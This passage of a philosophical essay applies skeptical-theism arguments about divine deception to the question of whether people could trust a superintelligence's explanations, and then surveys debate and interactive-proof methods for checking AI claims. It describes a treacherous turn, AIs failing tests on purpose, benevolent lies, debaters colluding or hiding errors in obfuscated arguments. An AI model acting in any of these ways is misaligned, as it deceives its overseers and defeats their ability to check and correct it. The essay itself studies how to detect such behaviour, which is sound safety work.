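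Hendricks, in *We are Not in the Dark*, imagines a world in which Mount Baker is the tallest mountain in the universe. A tourist who believes her guide when he tells her this can know that no mountain is taller, even though she has no good reason to think that the mountains she has heard of are representative of all mountains. Hendricks concludes that skeptical theism blocks only one way of ruling out a divine lie, namely looking for a reason for it and finding none. People may know in some other way that God isn't lying.

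This is a good answer to critics who think skeptical theism alone makes God's word worthless. It would help the engineers much less, because it implies only that they can have knowledge if the superintelligence is honest. Mount Baker is not actually even the tallest mountain in Washington State, but a tourist who trusted her guide would feel just as sure that he was right. Like the buyer of the accurate thermometer, the engineers could have excellent evidence and no grounds to rely on it.

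Hendricks has two more replies for people who reject externalism. The first is that it may seem to a believer that God is unlikely to have a good reason to lie, and on some theories that impression justifies the belief unless something undermines it. By Law's rule, not knowing the chance of a lie would undermine it, but Hendricks sees no reason to think that skeptical theism does. The second reply uses the philosopher William Alston's view that a belief is justified if it comes from an established social practice that isn't massively incoherent. Christians have formed beliefs from the Bible for centuries, so those beliefs don't rest on God's word alone. A referee pointed out that, on this view, people could start with bad testimony, make a practice of accepting it, and leave their descendants with justified beliefs. Hendricks accepts this. It would be a strange way to come to trust a superintelligence,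 because the engineers would have no justification for believing it, while their great-grandchildren would be justified by the established practice of believing it.

### Wielenberg's revision

In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) now concedes to his critics that the modest claims skeptical theists make do not by themselves cast doubt on God's word. He attributes the doubt to the amount of evil that nobody can explain, together with what he takes to be God's record of deception.

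There is a vast amount of evil that people can't explain. If the fawn's suffering were the only case, they could reasonably assume that God had a good reason for it, as he did for other evils. Wielenberg argues that, if God exists, the best explanation for so much unexplained evil is that humans understand little about why God does anything. He calls this view opaque theism. He imagines a bag that holds all of God's mysterious actions. Skeptical theists want to say only that the bag isn't empty, but Wielenberg thinks it is overflowing.

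Wielenberg cites the Bible as evidence that God has deceived people. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that the end of the age will come before their generation passes away, and it did not. Non-Christians generally think that Jesus was mistaken, and many Christians read the passage differently, so this part of the argument depends on a disputed interpretation. Wielenberg compares God to a waiter who has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons you can't fathom. Knowing this, you could no longer presume that the waiter would be truthful with you.

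Wielenberg thinks that opaque reasons and a record of deception undermine trust in God's word more together than either would alone. If God had lied before but people understood why, they could ask whether the same reason applied now. If his reasons were obscure but he had never deceived anyone, people could perhaps infer that he was reliable. Wielenberg limits his conclusion to what God says about the future, because the deceptions he cites are mostly about future events.

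He holds that the combination removes all the support God's word would otherwise give such claims. This seems too strong. If a being deceives people in one out of ten yes-or-no forecasts, and nobody can tell which, its word should still raise their belief in a forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. But 0.9 is well short of 0.99, so its word alone could not be levering evidence.

The revised argument is easier to apply to an AI than the original, because people could investigate both of its parts. They could count how often they had failed to understand why a superintelligence allowed something, and how often they had caught it lying. If it had lied only to prevent panics, they might still trust it about matters that would never cause one.

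### Lies a benevolent superintelligence might tell

A hostile superintelligence would have reasons to lie about why it permits something, but a benevolent one might too. Perhaps it leaves the pass open because the dam might fail, which would make the pass the only way out of the region. If it announced this, thousands of people would flee at once and some would die on the road, so it tells the engineers that the pass is open for ambulances. It is right to keep the pass open, and it may be right to lie, but the engineers now have a false belief about why it is letting people die.

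They would at least be correct that there was a good reason. It would be worse if the superintelligence had misjudged the traffic and ten people had died last year for nothing. Suppose it also issues flood warnings, which save a hundred lives a year as long as people act on them, and it predicts that many people would ignore the warnings if it admitted the mistake. If it cared only about saving lives, it might make up the story about the ambulances. Its benevolence would then lead it to make deaths it should not have permitted look justified, and the engineers can rely on its explanations only if that almost never happens.

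Such lies could be very rare among all its statements and still greatly weaken its explanations as evidence. If it made a million statements a year, 100 of which explained bad permissions, and it told convincing lies in 50 of those and nowhere else, it would tell the truth 99.995% of the time. But half of its bad permissions would come with a convincing explanation, so on the earlier figures, hearing such an explanation should raise the engineers' belief to only about 0.66.

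### A rule against lying

If people knew that a superintelligence would never lie, even when a lie would do more good than the truth, Wielenberg's original argument would not apply to it. His fourth premise is that we have no good reason to think God would refrain from a justified lie, but knowing that the AI followed a strict rule against lying would give people such a reason in its case. A reader who commented on Law's draft argued similarly that someone who agrees with Kant that lying is always wrong can put the chance of God lying at zero. Another reader replied that skeptical theists already assume that a great enough good can justify a terrible evil, which is hard to combine with absolute prohibitions. An AI's designers would not need to settle that dispute, because they could try to train it to weigh harms against benefits when it decides about roads, but never to lie about its decisions.

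At least one developer has published a rule close to this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that honesty in general is not one of the model's hard constraints, or absolute rules, but should function as "something quite similar to one". Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", and this rules out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. This is stricter than ordinary human morality. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi, who keeps a similar code, observes that many good people tell white lies more freely.

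The rule has limits that would matter to the engineers. "Basically never" allows exceptions, and even very rare ones could do a lot of damage if they all concerned bad permissions. Anthropic also wrote the document for its general-access models and notes that some specialized models do not fully fit it. An AI managing a region's roads might be one of them.

A strict rule against lying would make any lie that people caught easier to interpret. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that if Anthropic caught Claude doing something suspicious, Claude could say it had needed to lie because the company's plans were endangering humanity and it could not have persuaded anyone in time. The commenter's concern was that some staff would believe this and the company would fail to conclude that its methods weren't working. Catching an AI in a deliberate lie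 proves little if it is allowed to tell justified lies, but shows that it doesn't follow its rule if it is forbidden to lie at all.

Even if people had never caught the AI in a lie, they would still need evidence that it follows the rule. Its own assurance would be worthless, since a liar would say the same thing, and a published rule shows only what the developer wanted. A rule against lying also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it permits silence. In the dam case, an honest superintelligence could decline to explain, which would put the engineers back in Rowe's position. If it declined only when the truth was alarming, its silence would be alarming too, so it would sometimes have to stay silent about things that didn't matter.

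### What a clean record is worth

People often decide whether to trust someone by looking at how that person has behaved before. Wielenberg thinks this might work even for a being we don't understand, provided it had never deceived anyone. Law had already argued that it would not. In his example, Bert makes ten assertions, and you check seven and find them all true. Normally you would believe the other three. But if you have no idea whether Bert is a con man, the seven true assertions give you little reason to believe the rest, because con men tell the truth at first to win people's confidence.

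In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar possibility for AI, which he calls a treacherous turn. An AI with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak and reveals those goals only when nobody can stop it. It might also fail tests on purpose so that people underestimate it.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher argued that Bostrom reasons like a skeptical theist. Bostrom's critics infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe in tests. Bostrom replies that humans may not see the AI's real purposes, much as skeptical theists reply to Rowe that humans may not see God's. The theists use this reply to discount evidence that looks bad, whereas Bostrom uses it to discount evidence that looks good.

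Danaher worries about where such doubt would end. If an AI could hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist, and he asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might be biding its time. One response is to call this absurd and abandon or revise Bostrom's idea. People ignore David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and perhaps they should ignore this doubt too. The other response is to accept the doubt, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he suggests that the doubt may be better founded for an AI than for God, because believers can treat the whole world as evidence of God's intentions, while testers see an AI only in an artificial environment.

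A position between these two responses is possible. The sun doesn't behave differently when people are watching it, but a hostile AI would have a reason to. The doubt comes from that possible motive, so it applies only to systems that could plan such a deception. Watson's engineers had designed it to find answers to quiz questions and had little reason to think it could plan anything over years, whereas a superintelligence almost certainly could.

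The value of a clean record depends on how many untrustworthy systems would have produced the same one. Suppose engineers think a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or hostile, and that one hostile system in ten would be patient enough to behave perfectly until it was strong. A long clean record rules out the other nine, so it should raise the engineers' belief that the system is trustworthy from 0.5 to about 0.91. More years of good behavior would not raise it further while the system was still weak. The record could raise it to 0.99 only if no more than about one hostile system in a hundred were that patient. A superintelligence would presumably understand the advantages of patience, so the real share of hostile systems that would wait might be much higher.

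A long run of accurate forecasts would be better evidence than good behavior alone. It is strong evidence of skill, because a bad forecaster can't produce one at will. If the superintelligence had predicted the effects of 200 road closures, and later counts of deaths had matched its predictions, the engineers could worry much less about honest mistakes, at least on similar roads. But they would learn very little about its motives, because a hostile system could forecast just as well.

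Evidence of honesty has to come from occasions when a dishonest system would probably have lied. Bert can exploit your checks only if he can guess which seven claims you will check. If you chose at random after he had made all ten, and could check any of them, he would risk exposure every time he lied. The engineers could likewise wait until the superintelligence had explained its permissions, then choose some of the explanations at random and investigate them thoroughly. If 5% of the explanations were false, and an investigation always exposed a false one, the chance that 100 investigations would find nothing wrong is about 0.6%. The engineers would have to sample only explanations of permissions, because if they picked 100 statements from the million in the earlier example, they would miss all 50 lies about 99.5% of the time.

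People could check a superintelligence's statements more easily than God's. Law notes that scholars disagree about which statements attributed to God are genuine and what they predict, whereas the engineers could keep a complete log of what the superintelligence told them. But random checks work only on claims that people can investigate, which excludes a claim about a famine two centuries from now. They also don't fully answer Bostrom, because a hostile system that expected them might tell the truth only while the engineers could shut it down.

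Admissions that nobody could have forced would be harder for a dishonest system to fake. Suppose the superintelligence reports that four people died because it misjudged a road, a mistake nobody would otherwise have discovered. A system that lied to protect its reputation would hardly ever volunteer this. A very patient deceiver might, to gain trust for a bigger lie later, but it would be less likely to if admissions reduced its power. The evidence of honesty would be stronger if the engineers took some roads out of its control after each admission and it kept reporting its mistakes anyway.

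## How a debate between two AIs could expose a bad reason

Random investigations can catch a superintelligence in a lie, but only about things that people can investigate. Another AI might be able to investigate things that people can't. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge who is weaker than both. If a superintelligence gave a bad reason for permitting a harm, its opponent could win by showing the judge what was wrong with that reason.

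### Alaska or Bali

In a debate, both AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge then decides which AI gave the most useful true information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

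The full case for either place is a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, and the judge sees only one branch. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was the wrong answer. If both sides always make their strongest move, the branch they follow is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

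All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### Halving the dispute

Suppose the superintelligence says that the 30,000 small effects of closing the mountain pass add up to fourteen deaths a year, and its opponent says nine. The engineers can't estimate 30,000 effects. But the superintelligence can give separate totals for the first 15,000 and the last 15,000. If its overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The superintelligence then splits that half in two, and so on. After 15 rounds they disagree about a single effect, such as how late the blood deliveries would be, and the engineers only have to check that one.

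Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below an enormous number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can decide correctly after reading very few bits of a debate.

The 2018 proposal includes a theorem about how far this goes. It replaces the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. With one AI to propose solutions, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a giant sudoku can be completed. With two AIs taking turns, the answer to a question q is yes when

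there is a statement x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is a statement x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

The side arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when this holds. Formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than the class that H could handle with one AI.

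The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge, H, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates in front of people. Human judges may believe whichever side they already agreed with, and experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) test whether debate corrects them.

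### A cheaper way to save seven lives

In the simpler version of the mountain road case, where the reason is the delay to ambulances, an opponent might argue, without disputing the forecast of fourteen deaths, that the region could keep the pass open and put barriers on the three worst bends, where seven of the ten deaths happen. The barriers would cost less than a month of snow plowing.

The superintelligence replies that barriers would trap drifting snow and block the pass for most of the winter, when ambulances need it most. The opponent answers that solid barriers would do this but steel cables would not, because snow blows through them. It adds that a neighboring region strung cables along a similar pass six years ago and has had no extra closures since. The engineers can check this by asking the region for its road log. If the log shows no extra closures, the superintelligence has lost,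 unless it can show that the two passes differ in a way that matters.

Its original explanation could have been accurate in every detail, but it failed as a justification because it compared only two options, and the engineers hadn't thought of a third. An opponent trying to win will point out the omission that most weakens the other side's case.

### When the opponent finds nothing

Suppose instead that the opponent looks for a better option or an error in the forecast and shows the engineers nothing. If they conclude that the reason is good, they are making the noseeum inference again, with the opponent doing the looking. Being shown no flaw supports that conclusion only if the opponent would probably have shown them a flaw had there been one.

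To expose a bad reason, the opposing AI would have to find the flaw, choose to report it, and present it in a form the engineers could recognize. On the earlier figures, the superintelligence gave convincing explanations for 95% of its good reasons and 90% of its bad ones. The table shows what the engineers should believe when the opponent fails to defeat a convincing explanation, assuming the opponent never talks them out of a good reason.

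| Share of convincing bad reasons that the opponent exposes | Belief that the reason is good, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.99 |

A good opponent could therefore help greatly. But if it found 90% of the flaws, reported 90% of those, and got the engineers to recognize 90% of those it reported, it would expose only 73% of the bad reasons, and belief would rise to about 0.80. CORNEA also requires the engineers to have grounds for thinking the opponent is this good.

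### Errors that neither side can find

Halving the dispute works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often keep the opponent from knowing this. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a few errors, and both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

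Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one is false could factor RSA-2048. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same problem.

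A judge might see through that example, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such arguments, the debater repeatedly picks a relevant sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains an error, but even the debater may not know where it is.

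In the mountain road example, the superintelligence might support its total with 30,000 forecasts, 300 of which are exaggerated enough to reverse the verdict. The opponent has evidence from other regions that closing a pass rarely kills fourteen people a year, but it can't tell which forecasts are wrong. If the engineers check 20 forecasts at random, they will find no errors about 82% of the time. They would also find no errors if every forecast were correct and a dishonest opponent insisted that there was an error somewhere.

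Such an argument isn't how the debater actually reached its conclusion, but that is weak evidence of dishonesty here. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters may also have to argue for a conclusion differently from how they reached it. An expert may know an answer through intuitions built up over years, and have to construct a long argument from scratch for a judge who lacks them.

The honest side could still win if it convinced the judge that, if there were a flaw, its opponent would be expected to demonstrate it. This is Wykstra's condition applied to a debate, though Barnes and Christiano do not mention him. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single error, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many errors.

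### Writing everything down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on arguments short enough to write out in full. In its simplest protocol, one AI writes down every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and people check only that step. An honest opponent won't miss an error, because rechecking all the steps takes only slightly more computing than producing them.

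"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument, provided that small shifts in people's judgments can't add up to a different conclusion. When judgments vary from person to person, a single debate accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time (completeness) and a false one at most 40% of the time (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error less likely.

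The new protocol also prevents a dishonest superintelligence from rigging the chance events in a forecast. Simulating a winter on the lake road means picking which days are icy, and a dishonest superintelligence could pick them so that each day looked plausible but the winter as a whole was improbably bad. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the new protocol, both sides supply a random number at each step, and the protocol combines the two, so neither side can choose which days are icy.

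Debate can work only if a complete argument exists in steps that people could check. The superintelligence could write out 30,000 forecasts, but perhaps not the kind of judgment AlphaZero uses in chess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that very powerful AIs may do computations that can't be written out at a manageable length in a form people could check.

The proofs also assume that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about any step. In one example, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If its opponent objects, raters vote, and the AI wins when the share who agree is close to three-quarters. A step therefore counts as correct if it matches human judgment, so if most engineers shared a mistaken belief about snow barriers, the protocol would enforce it. Brown-Cohen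 and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

### Making the liar find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) relies on robustness instead, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. A human judges the last sub-claim. At each stage the prover gains only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

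Suppose a dishonest prover has hidden one false sub-claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover can't give a better estimate, so it has almost nothing to gain by challenging the estimator. The estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the error.

The paper proves that an honest prover can beat any estimator if the prover knows the answers to its sub-claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities only slightly change the conclusion. (The first version's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.) If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it. The engineers might then close the pass when they should leave it open, but instability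 would not help the superintelligence defend a bad reason.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so a bad reason could still get through on a particular road. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists for each prover, but its method for constructing one requires knowing the true answers. In practice, training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The estimator might also need a lot of computing, because the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

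### Two meanings of "sensitive"

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a protocol with a guarantee for every individual question. One AI splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The other can object that too small a number of errors could reverse the conclusion, and the first AI loses if the objection is correct. If the second AI doesn't object, it draws a sub-claim at random for the two to debate further.

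In the main example, an AI says that two-thirds of the published papers on some question support its claim. If half or fewer actually do, the AI must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers. At least a quarter of its list is then false, so checking 16 random entries would find a false one about 99% of the time. But if the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support its claim, a single false entry could reverse the majority. Its opponent would have to check all 50, so it objects, and the AI loses the debate.

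Li and colleagues call an argument "sensitive" if a few wrong sub-claims could reverse its conclusion. Philosophers often use the same word for evidence that would have been different if the claim had been false, which is close to what CORNEA requires. Excluding sensitive arguments, as the protocol does, helps spot checks provide this second kind of sensitive evidence. If one error in thousands of steps can make an argument fail, a few random checks will probably look the same whether its conclusion is true or false. If the argument can fail only because of many errors, the checks will probably look different, and so pass the discernible-difference test.

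Suppose closing the pass would have 30,000 equal effects that together cause fourteen deaths. For the true total to be ten, about 29% of those effects would have to be false, so 14 random checks would expose the error 99% of the time. If instead 15,100 equal effects favored leaving the pass open and 14,900 favored closing it, 101 errors among the 15,100 would be enough to reverse the verdict. Checking one of the 15,100 at random would then have only about a 1 in 150 chance of finding an error.

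Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so a liar gains nothing by hiding the errors. But the guarantee weakens as the debate gets deeper. If each level gives a one in four chance of following the error, a debate three levels deep has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching it, and about 300 runs would make the engineers 99% sure of catching it.

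They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. As in the earlier protocols, those answers count as the truth, which is a lot to assume in the case of the mountain road. If fourteen deaths a year were divided equally among 30,000 effects, each effect would cause one death every 2,100 years, which no engineer could observe. The debate would have to continue down to something like a delivery log, and the engineers would have to read it correctly.

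### Knowing more instead of computing more

A month later, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, questioned these theorems' assumption that an AI's advantage over people comes mostly from computing power. They think it probably comes more from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people haven't. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are intractable in general. They suggest it can do this because it has learned what naturally occurring cases are like.

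This is a serious objection in the mountain road case. The superintelligence might have learned from millions of journeys that drivers on roads like this one ignore detour signs after dark. There may be no step in its reasoning that the engineers can check, because the pattern is spread across all the journeys. Barnes and Christiano had likewise described debate as a way to verify step-by-step reasoning rather than knowledge generalized from data. The engineers could still test the superintelligence's predictions about drivers, but the debate would add less.

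Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy may exist without the AIs ever learning it. In a case they construct, a debater with the right answer must guess an opening argument, and earlier debates don't help it guess. Opposed debaters can keep getting half their answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. They also find that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. In some cases, if the judge errs k times, debaters who would make d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d.

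They therefore suggest that training AIs to cooperate may be promising. This would be risky for the engineers, because it assumes that both AIs want the truth to come out, which is what the engineers are trying to establish.

### Arguing with a copy

A superintelligence's debate opponent has to be about as capable as it is, and the easiest way to get one is to copy it. Irving and colleagues recommend training the system against a copy of itself. They also suggest letting each copy see the other's internal activity, which they expect would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not always easy to refute.

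A copy may share the original's mistakes. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) had three copies of the same language model answer multiple-choice questions and then discuss them. In one comparison, discussion corrected a wrong majority 804 times and turned a right majority wrong 251 times. Copies can therefore catch some of each other's errors, though they presumably catch chance slips more often than errors they all learned in training.

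A copy might also struggle to argue against an honest mistake. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect on questions without an agreed answer. If it also holds for forecasts, a copy that had to attack a false claim it believed would be less persuasive than the original defending that claim.

Collusion between the two AIs would be worse. Suppose the superintelligence really keeps the pass open to supply the data center, and its copy wants the same thing. The copy might find a decisive flaw in the explanation and keep quiet. The two would not need to communicate, since each could predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Irving and colleagues make one side's win the other's loss partly to prevent this. They warn that rewarding both sides for apparent honesty could lead them to agree on consistent lies. But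 the scoring deters collusion only if the two AIs care more about winning than about the data center. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that it is realistic to assume equal ability, proper incentives and a truthful debater, and they look for ways to check a single AI instead.

The engineers could use an opponent from a different developer, though it might be weaker. Or they could test the copy by mixing 300 explanations containing deliberate errors in with the real ones and counting how many it exposed. If it exposed all 300, they could be fairly confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of errors like those. But the test would cover only errors that people had thought of and could recognize, and a colluding copy would try to identify the test explanations.

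## How people could check parts of a justification they cannot follow whole

The engineers may not need an opposing AI. They could question the superintelligence on its own and believe its claims only if they passed checks that false claims would probably fail. The engineers wouldn't have to know how it thinks or follow its whole argument. It would have no second AI to collude with, but the engineers would have to carry out the checks themselves.

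### Telling two colas apart

Suppose a friend says that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin where she can't see it to decide which one to pour, then ask her which it is. If she can't taste a difference either, she will be right half the time, and the chance that she gets seven glasses in a row right is 1 in 128. That is below the limit of about 1% that Perrine derived, so seven correct answers should take you from suspended judgment to belief. You would then know that the colas differ without knowing how.

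The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little that a claim is true. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can usually convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

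A check is sound if false claims are unlikely to pass it. The engineers had no sound check, because the superintelligence could make 90% of its bad reasons convincing. A blind taste test with enough pours is sound, because if your friend can't taste the difference between two colas, eloquence won't help her identify which one you poured each time.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can settle with perfect players. His result does not make debate unnecessary because, as Chen and colleagues point out, his method needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form and fails when the computation consults something opaque, such as human judgment or the web. No single-prover method can handle every such computation. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the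 verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues have a method for results that would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. In one version, the number of answers that people must check is proportional to 1 divided by that share and does not grow with the length of the computation. To make results less sensitive to wrong answers, they suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

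### A checker who makes mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a fallible person who checks the claims of an AI with unlimited computing power. The claim stays the same in every round. The person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim after a single failed check, or if the rounds run out before there is enough evidence.

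Passed checks raise a running score, which starts at 1. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and c the chance that the person does it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as the person really does it is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable risk of believing something false. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20.

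Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the claim is false, the chance that the person ever accepts it is at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. If the claim is true and the AI is honest, the chance that the person accepts it is at least the chance that the AI answers adequately in a round times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all rounds.

Neither guarantee assumes that the rounds are independent, which matters because repeated answers from the same system are not. The limit on each check has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

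The table shows the guarantees for checks that would catch a false claim half the time, assuming a 5% risk and an AI that always answers adequately when its claim is true.

| Chance that the person does each check correctly | Passes needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
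| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |

A careless checker may reject most true claims, even if it is well protected against false ones. Extra checks make this worse because each gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the total time and attention are fixed, extra checks also leave less for each one. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, with a 10% limit on accepting false claims and a 20% limit on rejecting true ones, a review can use two to eleven checks. A single check is too weak, and with twelve the review can no longer guarantee the 20% limit.

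Both q and c have to be estimated, and c will be hard to establish for a superintelligence. The value of c has to hold even if the AI presents accurate answers in a way that makes people more likely to misread them. An average success rate from tests on volunteers wouldn't show that it does.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models rather than people, in which one model defended its answers and a second checked them. On GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change of answer. At those rates, acceptance should raise belief in an answer from 0.5 to about 0.82. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the same checker accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, a slight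 reason to doubt the answer. Another pair of models did better on those questions, with the checker accepting 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

The checking model followed neither the scoring rule nor a list of prescribed checks, so these figures don't test the guarantees. But they show the risk of relying on a checker when the questions are too hard for it. Haiku kept approving answers to such questions, and its approval no longer indicated whether the answers were correct.

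### One fault in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that draws up a ten-session conference schedule and says the schedule has no conflicts. This claim breaks into 100 requirements, one of which is that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. Suppose that requirement fails and the other 99 are met.

If an organizer checks requirements at random without repeating any, each check adds one percentage point to the chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance therefore takes 95 of the 100 checks, which saves little work over checking everything. If a bad schedule always had exactly one fault, 20 passed checks should raise belief that the schedule is sound from 0.5 to only about 0.56. Reaching 0.99 would take 99 checks.

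The scoring rule does even worse here because its draws are independent and can repeat. If the organizer does 90% of the checks correctly, it would take 332 passes in a row to bring the risk down to 5%, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a faultless schedule would then be below one in a quadrillion. If the organizer drew at random in only one round out of five and followed hunches in the rest, it would take 1,663 passes. The score gives no credit for hunches because the AI's answers might have prompted them.

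### Freivalds' test

Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them, A and B, gives a third. If an AI says that the product is C, people can test the claim without redoing the multiplication, using a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

A checker can toss a coin for each column of C and add up the columns whose coins come up heads. The checker then adds up the same columns of B and multiplies A by the resulting column. If C is the product of A and B, the two answers must match.

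For example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The true product is [19 22; 43 50], but the AI gives 51 instead of 50. If the coins pick only the second column, B contributes (6, 8), which A turns into (22, 50). The AI's column is (22, 51), so the error shows. It also shows if the coins pick both columns, but not if they pick only the first or neither. Two of the four possible tosses expose it.

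Each run of the test misses a wrong answer at most half the time. If an entry in C is wrong and the coins for all the other columns have already landed, changing the coin for that entry's column from tails to heads changes the mismatch in its row by exactly the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero both times. Five runs with fresh coins all miss a wrong answer at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%, and seven runs bring this below 1%. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while one run of the test takes three million.

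One check out of 100 would reveal the schedule's single fault, while at least half of about a million possible checks would reveal a single wrong number in a grid of 20 rows and columns. Spot checks are efficient when one error shows up in many places, and the length and difficulty of the original work hardly matter.

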